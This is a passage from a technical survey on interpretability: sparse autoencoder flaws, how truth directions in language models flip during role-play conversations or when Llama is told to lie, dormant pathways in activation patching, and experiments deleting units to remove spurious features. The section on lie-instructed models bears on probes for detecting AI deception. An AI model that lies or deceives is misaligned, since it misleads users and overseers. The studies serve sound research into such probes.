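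Huang, Jiang and colleagues tried to repair TopK SAEs by training them on pairs of paraphrases. They added a penalty whenever a feature active on the first text did not score clearly above the features just below the cut-off on the second. On texts not used to develop the method, this raised the sensitivity of the rarer features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Those features were still inactive on nearly half of the paraphrases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already high, it rose from 0.929 to 0.946. In Gemma-2-9B it fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.639, a difference that could be due to chance.

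A developer who already knows which concepts matter can also train the SAE with labels. According to *AlignSAE* (2025), an ordinary SAE spread each tested concept over hundreds or thousands of features, and no single feature accounted for much of any concept. A second stage of training with concept labels gathered each concept into a compact set of features that a developer can target directly. This would make a deletion easier to specify, but it sacrifices the main advantage of an SAE, its ability to find concepts nobody has labelled. The labelled examples also come from a particular distribution, so the developer still has to check those features on other kinds of input.

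SAEs made mistakes even on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, in which every concept is a direction by construction. Language models may not store every concept as a direction, which could contribute to the remaining faults, but it can't explain the mistakes on the artificial data. One likely cause is that an SAE with fewer features than there are concepts can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several concepts in one feature. The obvious remedy is a wider SAE, but in language models wider SAEs have had more absorption and, in most of the designs tested, lower sensitivity.

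## How context changes what a direction encodes and does

A language model computes each token's activation from all the text before it, so the same question can produce different activations at the start of a conversation and after several exchanges. Auditors usually fit or inspect a direction on short inputs. If the direction represents something different later in a conversation, deleting it there removes information they didn't intend to remove. Even if its meaning stays the same, deleting it can have different effects in different contexts, because later layers combine the edited activation with information from the rest of the input.

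### A factuality direction that flips

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one such direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They assembled yes/no questions about basic science and the model's identity, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "yes" correct about as often as "no". They showed the model each question with each answer and recorded its activation on the word "yes" or "no". They used logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, to separate the activations for correct answers from those for incorrect ones.

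The fitted direction gives each question q and answer a a score φ(q, a), which is higher when the answer looks correct. To summarise a set of questions, the researchers added up the differences between the score of the correct answer, a⁺, and that of the incorrect answer, a⁻:

margin = Σ (φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻))

If "no" scores 3 on the question about sound and "yes" scores −3, that question adds 6 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −6. A negative margin therefore means the direction ranks false answers above true ones.

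A short prompt turned the margin negative on science questions that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two false answers followed, one of them that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. A direction for ethical and unethical answers flipped in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked the answer the model was expected to give. In ordinary use the expected answer is also the true one, so short prompts cannot separate the two. They therefore refitted the direction on questions asked both normally and after the opposite-day prompt, labelling the answers by their truth in both cases. The new direction no longer depended on whether the prompt inverted the model's answers.

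They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin on general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both, but the margin on questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed too:

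| Questions | Correct with no earlier text | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The labels for the consciousness questions are disputable because they count a denial of subjective experience as factual. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. In either case, an auditor who tested the direction only on general facts, even late in the conversation, would have found almost nothing wrong.

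Several variations suggest that the flip depends on the role the model is playing. When Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, the result was similar. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved it, and a story about a language model with the same name as the tested model becoming conscious moved it somewhat more. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies undid part of the shift about chakras.

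Lampinen and colleagues prefer this role-play account to the idea that the model changed its beliefs. If they are right, the direction may track what the current speaker would call true, which matches the truth when the speaker is an ordinary assistant. The evidence comes from only a few conversations and concepts. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

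The same study found that earlier text can reverse the effect of an edit. For this test, the researchers fitted a new direction, at the token just before the answer, which predicted whether the answer would be "yes". With no earlier text, adding this direction to the activations made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same edit made it more likely to answer "no". On the consciousness questions, however, the edit worked much the same way before and after the conversation. A developer who had tested the edit only on the long consciousness conversation would have had good reason to trust it, but would have missed the reversal in the chakras conversation. Because this test used a different direction, it does not show how the model uses the factuality direction.

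### A changed meaning or a badly fitted direction

When a direction fails in a new context, the model may encode the concept differently there, or the researcher may have fitted the wrong direction in the first place. To tell these apart, an auditor can fit one direction in the new context and another on both contexts together, then test them on questions not used for fitting. If a single direction separates true from false in both contexts, the original fit was bad. If each context has an accurate direction but no single direction works in both, the model's encoding has changed.

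| Direction fitted in the new context | Direction fitted on both contexts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate there | Accurate in both | The original direction was badly fitted |
| Accurate there | Inaccurate in at least one | The model encodes the concept differently in the new context |
| Inaccurate there | Inaccurate there | No single direction separates true from false in the new context |

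By this standard, the opposite-day failure came from a bad fit, because fitting the direction on both kinds of prompt fixed it. The flips during conversations are harder to classify. The repaired direction also failed in conversations, but Lampinen and colleagues fitted it only on general questions. A direction fitted on topical questions from many conversations might still work in a new conversation.

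In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that context can change an encoding. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to answer truthfully or to lie, and computed a separate factuality direction for each instruction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. In the early and middle layers, once the activations for true and false statements had separated, the two directions were almost parallel. They diverged from about layer 9 and were nearly opposite in the later layers. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction to lie, and also appeared when a prompt only gave the model a motive to deceive, such as a salesperson's commission.

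If the directions were exactly opposite, no single direction could work under both instructions. Let d be the average difference between true and false statements when the model is honest, so that the difference is −d when it lies. For any direction w,

⟨w, −d⟩ = −⟨w, d⟩

so if w ranks true statements higher on average under one instruction, it ranks them lower under the other. Real directions are only nearly opposite, which leaves a small part of the difference that a shared direction could use. This may explain how Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that withstood opposite day. They also chose the layer partly by how well the direction did on that prompt, and in Llama's earlier layers a shared direction would have been easy to find. A direction can therefore have a consistent meaning in one layer and lose it a few layers later.

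Researchers already disagreed about truth directions before these studies. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier papers in which such directions did not always carry over from one phrasing to another. Poor fitting could cause this. For example, a direction fitted only on plain statements might capture the absence of the word "not" as well as truth.

Contrast-consistent search also seems to produce bad fits. It looks for a factuality direction without labels, by searching for a signal that behaves consistently across yes and no answers. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of general facts correctly in a short prompt. After a long conversation, many of the 70 did worse than chance on general facts. The direction fitted with labels still separated those facts, so the information was still there, but the unlabelled search had not found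 the more stable direction for reading it.

How much a flip matters depends on the edit. Projecting out a direction sets the component along it to zero, whether that component is positive or negative, so projection still removes the distinction between true and false if the two merely swap sides. Steering towards "true" after a flip would push the model the wrong way. A dictionary feature cannot have a negative strength, so a feature that was active on false statements in short prompts might be active on true ones after a flip. Deleting it would then remove the opposite of what the auditor intended. If the direction tracks what the current speaker would affirm, even projection may remove information that the model uses to keep a fictional character or one side of a debate consistent.

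Context changes how a model represents a word, but the changes follow a pattern. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared how 23 language models represent words in different prompts. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that drew attention to, for instance, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They measured how far and in which direction each word's activation moved. The most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in these movements. However, concrete words tended to stay closer to the average direction of movement than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less.

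The pattern was similar enough across models that Hu and colleagues could use one model to predict how words move in a second. To predict a word's movement, they found the words that moved most like it in the first model and averaged those words' movements in the second. These predictions were much better than those from shuffled data. How words and their movements relate to each other stays stable here, while the position of any one word depends on the prompt.

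This does little to help someone who wants to subtract one fixed direction everywhere, but it suggests that an edit could in principle adjust to the context. The result may not extend to whole conversations. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, answers about chakras changed sides while general facts did not, so the relation between the two groups of answers also changed.

### How an average hides opposite effects

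Even if a unit's meaning is stable, its average effect can mislead. Suppose an auditor ablates a unit on 100 requests and measures the change in the probability of a flattering reply. On 80 emails it falls by 10 percentage points, and on 20 code reviews it rises by 15. The average change is

(80 × (−10) + 20 × 15) / 100 = −5

percentage points, which looks like a modest success. Deleting the unit has nevertheless made the code reviews more flattering. If code reviews grow to half of all requests, the average becomes +2.5 points, and the edit now increases the behaviour it was meant to reduce. The balance tips when code reviews reach 40% of requests. The standard deviation of the original changes is 10 points, twice the size of the average, and would have warned the auditor that the requests differ.

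An informal note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes two real cases of this kind. One involves a common test for language models called indirect object identification. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone. It must finish the sentence with the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary". A dictionary feature seemed important for the task when the researchers measured its effect on all the prompts, but its activations showed that it took part only when the names came in a particular order.

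In the other case, researchers shifted a model's answers to questions about gun rights using a steering vector, which is a direction added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. As they increased the vector's strength, the average answer moved smoothly as intended, but a significant fraction of individual answers moved the opposite way. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the average. It also warns against testing one explanation after another for the variance, since some will seem to fit by chance.

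Larger studies also support this. Hoang and colleagues cite experiments by Tan and colleagues (2024) and Braun and colleagues (2025) in which the effect of steering varied with the input and the wording of the prompt, and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. They also cite Anthropic's 2024 test of whether steering dictionary features could reduce social bias, as evidence that changing a feature can affect behaviour in ways that one would not predict from the texts that activate it. This matters for deletion because an auditor usually has little evidence besides those texts. However, steering is a rougher intervention than ablation, because it can push a feature well beyond its natural strength, while ablation only removes the activation already present.

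Ablating a dictionary feature always subtracts the same direction from the layer where it sits, and only the amount varies. Later attention heads and MLP blocks turn that subtraction into different changes in the output, depending on the rest of the text. This helps explain why Hoang and colleagues so rarely found a single direction of effect. They distinguish features that represent content, such as the country a city is in, from features that perform a function, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

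To find features of the second sort, they built 50,000 prompts for each of four tasks, divided into 1,000 groups with different words or rules. They kept features active on at least 90% of all the prompts for a task and on at least 90% of the prompts in nearly every group. A feature tied to one word would fail this test. Between 4 and 78 features passed for each combination of task and SAE. Removing each set lowered accuracy on its task by 4 to 82 percentage points, always more than removing equally active features chosen at random.

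Some of these features served several tasks. In one SAE, five features passed for a task of copying the word that followed a repeated sequence, and nine, including four of those five, passed for a task of choosing a label from trigger words. An auditor who saw such a feature only in prompts where the model copied offensive words might call it an "offensive language" feature, naming it after the words in those prompts rather than the function it served across prompts. Deleting it could also damage the model's ability to copy a name or follow a rule stated in the prompt.

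Outright reversals seem less common than this general variation. Of 10,632 features linked to countries, Hoang and colleagues classified only 14 as having effects that lay along a single line but pointed in opposite directions. To be counted, a feature had to show a clean pattern over the whole vocabulary, so a narrower measure, such as the probability of one kind of reply, could reverse more often.

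### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

An edit can produce the intended output by a route that the model does not use in normal running. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can happen in subspace patching, where a researcher replaces only part of an activation. To patch along a direction v from input A into input B, the researcher gives B's activation the component that A's has along v:

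x′_B = x_B + (⟨x_A, v⟩ − ⟨x_B, v⟩) v

If the model then behaves on B as it did on A, this suggests but does not prove that v carries the information that distinguishes them, because v can be the sum of two unrelated directions. The activation along one differs between A and B but has no effect on the later layers. The other is dormant, meaning that the activation along it hardly varies on normal inputs but would affect the later layers if it did.

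A layer with two numbers is enough to show the problem. Suppose its activation is (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B, and the later layers ignore the first number and output the second. The output is then 0 on both inputs. Let v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along v from A into B gives

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

and the output rises from 0 to 1. Patching either number by itself would have changed nothing.

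The same algebra applies to deletion. Projecting v out turns A's activation into (0.5, −0.5) and B's into (−0.5, 0.5), so the outputs become −0.5 and 0.5. The model now treats the two inputs differently, although it did not before. Ablation has therefore created a contribution here, contrary to the premise that it only removes one.

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They used optimisation to search one MLP block for a direction that carries the order of the names. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. When they left out the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing the block's entire activation made the preference slightly stronger, which suggests the block does not normally supply this information.

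The same method also found a valid direction in the residual stream. Patching along it reduced the preference by 141%, so that on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. Leaving out the ignored part of the direction lowered the figure only to 127.5%. The researchers recommend looking for directions in the residual stream at points that all computation must pass through, because earlier components can't bypass a patch there.

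Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that all of this is an ordinary fact about how networks spread information over several neurons, not an illusion. They also show that the test can reject a direction both sides consider sound. In a small network that Makelov and colleagues used as an illustration, the hidden values are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the third value carries the whole signal. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues remove the part of this third direction that the output weights ignore, patching keeps only 20% of its effect. They add that the direction in GPT-2's MLP block changed the model's answer on at most 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything.

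The objection weakens this test, but someone planning a deletion does not need to decide what counts as an illusion. In Wu and colleagues' example, deleting the third value changes the output from x to zero, so it removes something the network was using. In the example with two numbers, deletion introduces a difference. Replacing the whole layer's activation helps tell these cases apart, because it changes the output in the first network and has no effect in the second.

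A dormant pathway can also stay hidden during testing. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push activations outside the range that the model normally produces. They call the result a dormant behavioural change if an edit looks harmless in some contexts but alters behaviour in others. They illustrate it with a small network that chooses between classes A, B and C. After their edit, the scores are

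A = 0.25, B = 0.25, C = c − 0.5

where c is a value that the context supplies, and A wins ties with B. The network chooses A, as the researchers intended, as long as c is below 0.75. Above that it chooses C. Without the edit, it would not choose C for any value of c below 1. An auditor who tested only contexts with c between 0 and 0.7 would see a perfect edit, and every context between 0.75 and 1 would go wrong. Grant and colleagues point out that ruling out such changes would require testing every possible context, which nobody can do.

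A departure from the normal range can be harmless, since later layers may ignore it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often dormant pathways matter by planting some in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. They then ran the same kind of search that Makelov and colleagues had used. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successful patches it found worked mainly through planted pathways, at least when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. On subject-verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 Small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

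The results were more reassuring in models without planted pathways, where at most 0.8% of successful patches by standard methods depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions in that model, about 30% of its successful patches on subject-verb agreement showed signs of a dormant pathway. However, their check rarely detects pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. When they planted such pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of the cases.

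These experiments patched activations and did not permanently delete units. The risk for deletion is probably greatest when an auditor tries many directions and keeps the one whose removal gives the best output, because this also selects a direction by its effect on the output. A direction chosen by what it tracks on normal inputs is less likely to act through a dormant pathway.

### Later layers that compensate

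The studies of self-repair described earlier measured mainly how much later layers compensate for a deletion on average, but the amount may differ between kinds of input. Let c be the unit's contribution to an output, and r_g the part that later layers restore on inputs of kind g. The measured change is then

Δ_g = −c + r_g

Suppose the unit contributes 1 logit to an unwanted answer on both short questions and long documents. When the unit is ablated, later layers restore 0.8 of this contribution on the questions and 0.1 on the documents, so the answer's logit falls by 0.2 on the questions and 0.9 on the documents. An auditor who tests only short questions will conclude that the unit hardly matters, while one who tests only documents will think that deleting it nearly solves the problem. Although the unit contributes the same amount on both kinds of input, neither auditor's result predicts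 what deletion does on the other kind.

A small measured effect can therefore mean either that the model wasn't using the unit or that other parts of the model replaced its contribution. Compensation also interferes with tests for dormant pathways. Liu and Chen detect a pathway by forcing later neurons back into their normal range and measuring how much of the model's decision disappears. They caution that other components may react to this forcing, so the test can overstate how much the decision depended on the neurons' unusual activity.

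Compensation also means that several deletions can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. If two units can each fill in for the other, an auditor who ablates them one at a time in the intact model might approve both deletions, which together would remove a useful signal. The auditor therefore has to retest the remaining candidates in the edited model after every permanent deletion.

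## What happened when people chose units to delete

In three experiments, people inspected a model's units and chose which ones to delete, and researchers then tested the edited model on new inputs. All three used classifiers, which only have to choose a label. The deletions usually improved the classifier at its intended task, but in one case they increased the bias they were meant to reduce.

### Judging text features from word clouds

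In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had crowdworkers repair small text classifiers. Each classifier was a convolutional network with 30 filters, which are pattern detectors that slide along the text, each covering two, three or four words at a time. Each filter outputs one number, the strength of its best match in the text. The final layer scores each class by multiplying the 30 numbers by that class's weights and adding the results. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues treated each number as a unit.

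The researchers used a word cloud to show what each unit responds to. Every training text contributed the phrase that matched the filter best, and phrases that activated the unit more strongly appeared in larger type. Each cloud therefore covered the whole training set, not just the top 20 examples, but nothing outside it. Ten workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it fitted, or said it could be either. If the majority disagreed with the class the unit's weights favoured, the researchers set those weights to zero. They then retrained the final layer on the original data, keeping the deleted units switched off.

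A preliminary experiment tested whether people can tell from word clouds which units are useful. The researchers trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some units would be useful and others would not. They then divided each classifier's units into three groups of ten by the workers' ratings. Deleting the ten best-rated units lowered the macro F1 score (the average of the per-class F1 scores) from 0.732 to 0.676, while deleting the ten worst-rated units raised it slightly, to 0.743. In classifiers for product reviews, deleting the worst-rated units lowered the score from 0.829 to 0.821, so even those units were of some use.

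The ratings were much less informative for a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word. In the restaurant classifier, deleting the ten best-rated units changed the score by only 0.001, while deleting the middle group lowered it by 0.014. The word clouds may have described these units badly. The units also duplicated each other's information, since removing any two of the three groups of ten lowered the score by less than 0.04.

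### Less bias in one task and more in another

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then tried to reduce gender bias in two convolutional classifiers, one that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies and one that detected abusive posts. They measured bias by comparing error rates. In the biography task, a false negative is a nurse whom the classifier calls a surgeon. The false-negative gap is

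|FNR − FNR_men| + |FNR − FNR_women|

where FNR is the false-negative rate for all nurses, and the other two rates cover only biographies that mention men or women. If the classifier missed 10% of nurses overall, 35% of the male ones and 5% of the female ones, the gap would be 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The false-positive gap compares the opposite errors in the same way.

| Task | Who chose the units | Units deleted, out of 30 | Macro F1 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
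|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Crowdworkers | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One annotator, stricter rule | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive or not | Nobody | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive or not | Crowdworkers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abusive or not | One annotator, stricter rule | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

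The crowdworkers' choices more than halved the false-negative gap for nurses but lowered F1 by 0.016. In abuse detection, their choices made both gaps larger. The training data for that task was already known to be biased, and classifiers trained on it often label harmless texts about women as abusive.

The instructions told workers not to count gendered words as evidence for either class. But many units responded to phrases that were both gendered and abusive, such as "these girls are terrible", and workers reasonably judged these units relevant to abuse. The bias rose, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had not expected, probably because the retrained final layer relied more heavily on these mixed units once the others were gone.

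One annotator then applied a stricter rule and deleted every unit whose main phrases included gendered words, whatever else it detected. This narrowed both gaps in the abuse task but lowered F1 by 0.04. On a second collection of abusive comments, not used for training, F1 fell by about 0.01 and the false-positive gap changed little. The stricter rule reduced bias more because it deleted mixed units even when part of what they detected was useful. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that it is hard to decide whether to delete a unit that detects both useful and harmful patterns.

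The last experiment tested a classifier on a kind of text it had not been trained on. The researchers trained it to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an old collection of newsgroup messages. Several units that favoured atheism responded to the names of people who happened to post there, such as Keith and Schneider. Deleting an average of 14.3 units lowered macro F1 on other newsgroup posts from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it on web pages about religion from 0.731 to 0.799.

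The names did predict the label in the newsgroups, so someone testing only on data like the training data would have rejected the deletions. The benefit was much smaller where the training data contained fewer accidental correlations of this kind. In a classifier trained on clothing reviews, workers rejected a unit that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews but do not express approval. Deleting this and five other units raised macro F1 on music reviews from 0.695 to 0.701.

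In the bias and religion experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared the edited classifiers with the originals but not with classifiers with the same number of randomly chosen units deleted. They also retrained the final layer after every deletion, so these results combine the effects of deletion and retraining.

### Pruning named concepts from image classifiers

Yuksekgonul and colleagues did include a random comparison, and they tested deletions without retraining. Their models predict a label from scores for named concepts. To study human editing, they built nine sets of images. Each set had five classes, one of which had misleading training images. In one set, every keyboard in the training images appeared with a cat, but none of the keyboards in the test images did.

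Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, edited the nine models. For each model, they saw the names of the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They did not know which object had appeared in the training pictures, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per model.

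| Change to the model | Average accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Deleting the same number of concepts at random from the ten | 60.4% |
| Deleting the volunteers' choices | 71.9% |
| Deleting the concepts that helped most on images from the test setting | 74.0% |
| Retraining on images from the test setting | 82.4% |

Random deletions slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the volunteers' judgement and not just from making the model simpler. The volunteers achieved more than 80% of the improvement found by a step-by-step search that had access to the test setting. All 30 raised average accuracy across the nine models, and 26 improved at least six models, but only eight improved all nine. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, while accuracy on paintings, which had appeared with lamps in training, rose only from 58.0% to 60.7%.

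On balance, the edits barely changed accuracy on the other four classes. Overall accuracy rose from an average of 80.3% to 82.2%. The affected class makes up a fifth of the test images, so its gain of 9.9 points raised overall accuracy by about 2 points, which is the whole improvement.

The test sets were small, with about 50 images per class, so one image changes accuracy by about two percentage points. This may be why the volunteers' deletions beat retraining on three of the nine models. The small test sets also matter for the ten cases described earlier, in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues deleted a known spurious concept themselves. Deletion alone lowered accuracy in three of those cases, but only by one or two images each time. When they also scaled up the remaining weights, accuracy did not fall in any of the ten.

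The volunteers had an easier job than an auditor who must infer a unit's meaning from activating examples. The researchers started from a concept's name and used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to turn the name into a vector. The volunteers could decide from the word "whiskers" alone that a keyboard classifier should not use that concept, but they could not have noticed if the vector for "whiskers" also responded to something else. Their success is good evidence that people can judge relevance when the names are right, but the study did not test whether people can work out those names themselves.

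### Deleting dictionary features step by step

Marks and colleagues gave people the harder job in a procedure called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Their classifier, trained on male professors and female nurses, was a linear layer applied to the average activation over all tokens in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M. To repair it, they followed four steps.

They began by looking for the dictionary features that the classifier relied on. For a biography x with correct label y, let m be the classifier's loss, −log C(y | x), where C(y | x) is the probability it gives to the right answer. The effect of deleting a feature with strength f is

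effect = m(x | f = 0) − m(x)

A positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the feature's strength. They averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength, then multiplied the average by the change in strength. This left 67 features with large effects.

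They then read each feature's top-activating examples, which came from general web text and other documents, and checked how deleting the feature changed the model's predictions. They marked one feature for deletion because it responded to words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession.

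The third step was to set those 55 features to zero. An optional fourth step was to retrain the linear layer on the same biased biographies, leaving the language model unchanged.

Marks and colleagues tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on some groups. A classifier that relied only on gender would be right about every male professor and female nurse and wrong about everyone else, so its average accuracy would be 50% and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

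| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted after reading them | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same deletions, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with the help of gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with the help of gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
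| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Predictions unrelated to gender would agree with it 50% of the time. Deleting the features brought the classifier close to that level, and most of the improvement in profession accuracy came before any retraining. Choosing features by reading them worked as well on average as choosing them automatically with labels, and better for the worst group. The automatic method probably removed some features that also mattered for profession.

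Retraining the linear layer on the same biased biographies could have restored its use of gender if enough of that information remained. Instead, its agreement with gender fell a little further. The researchers chose which features to delete by reading them on general documents, and their judgements also carried over to biographies.

However, these features were unusually easy to interpret. In a separate rating exercise, the 30 most influential features for this task scored 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen features. Influential neurons scored 36.0, and Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could not tell which ones to delete. Raters often made the mistake of describing features by topic and overlooking grammar, so they might label a feature "politics" when it responded to plural nouns. An auditor who did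 the same might delete a grammatical feature while trying to remove a topic.

### Whether deleting words would have worked as well

Many of the features that Marks and colleagues found simply detected gendered pronouns or names, so critics of the experiment asked how much its result depended on features of individual words. Ten of the 55 deleted features came from the embedding layer, where the model first turns each token into a vector. Deleting only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, nearly as good as deleting all 55. Deleting only the other 45 gave an accuracy of 84% but a worst-group accuracy of 58.5%.

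Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*: 88% with all the SAEs, 86% with the embedding SAE alone and 84% without it.

This makes the experiment a weaker test of concept consistency than it appears, because a token has the same vector in every text at the embedding layer. A feature that responds to "she" in a web page must therefore respond the same way to "she" in a biography. The difficulties described in the previous section arise in later layers, where a token's vector also depends on the words before it.

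A simpler method did at least as well. The critics removed pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies, trained an ordinary classifier on what remained, and reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group. However, their classifier used an earlier layer than Marks and colleagues had, and the same approach reached only 86.5% at the original layer. With a different language model, a classifier that read only the embeddings reached 92.7%, so what the model computed after the embeddings hardly mattered for this task.

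Defenders of SHIFT accept this result but distinguish whether the method works as intended from whether it beats simpler alternatives. SHIFT did not leave enough gender information for the retrained classifier to use, which was one way it could have failed. But it may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deleting words fails. Accuracy of 84% without the embedding features is only weak evidence against this, because features in later layers can also respond to individual words.

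Reading features with SHIFT might reveal a spurious cue that nobody had thought of, whereas deleting the words for a cue requires already knowing about it. The biography experiment did not test this possible advantage, because the people who read the features had arranged the link between gender and profession and knew what to look for. The crowdworkers in the religion experiment did not know about the posters' names, but they still rejected enough of the right units to improve the classifier on web pages.

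### Repeating the test without human judges

To run the test on many more SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human reader with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it the five texts that activated a feature most strongly and the five tokens that the feature promoted most, and it rated how closely the feature was related to each concept. After they adjusted its instructions, it agreed moderately with their own labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model's usual mistake was to miss a real connection.

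They turned the result into a score for spurious correlation removal:

score = (A_deleted − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

The three terms are the accuracies of the edited classifier, the original biased classifier, and a classifier trained to predict the intended label directly. A score of 1 means the deletion recovered all the accuracy lost to the spurious cue, and 0 means it recovered none. The 55 deletions that Marks and colleagues made before retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86.

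Karvonen and colleagues added a second pair of professions, architects and journalists, and a set of Amazon reviews in which the type of product predicted whether the review was positive. The reviews are a harder test because no short list of pronouns reveals a customer's opinion. Deletion also improved classifiers based on Gemma-2-2B, which is larger than Pythia-70M. In the original biography task, a single SAE of a newer design (TopK) reached 90%, compared with 88% for the older SAEs at many places in the model.

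Classifiers based on Pythia-70M had relied mostly on gender, but those based on the larger Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. To obtain a clear effect, the researchers reversed the task and deleted profession features to improve the prediction of gender. With the best-performing SAE, accuracy on gender rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, while accuracy on profession fell from 86% to 65%. Whether a feature is useful or spurious therefore depends on what the classifier is meant to predict.

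SAEs' scores with and without the judge were closely correlated (r = 0.81), so the researchers also offered a faster version that omits the judge. It trains a second classifier to predict the spurious label and deletes the features that contribute most to that classifier. This requires labels for the spurious cue, which SHIFT was designed to do without. Nobody interprets the features, so the result depends on the dictionary and not on an auditor's skill.

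Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included this test in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They chose deletion because it is a strict test. Pushing a few important features can change a model's behaviour even when many others carry the same concept, but deletion removes the concept only if the auditor has found every feature that carries it. Matryoshka SAEs, whose design reduces absorption, did best. On several of the benchmark's tasks, however, methods that do not use an SAE did better than any SAE.

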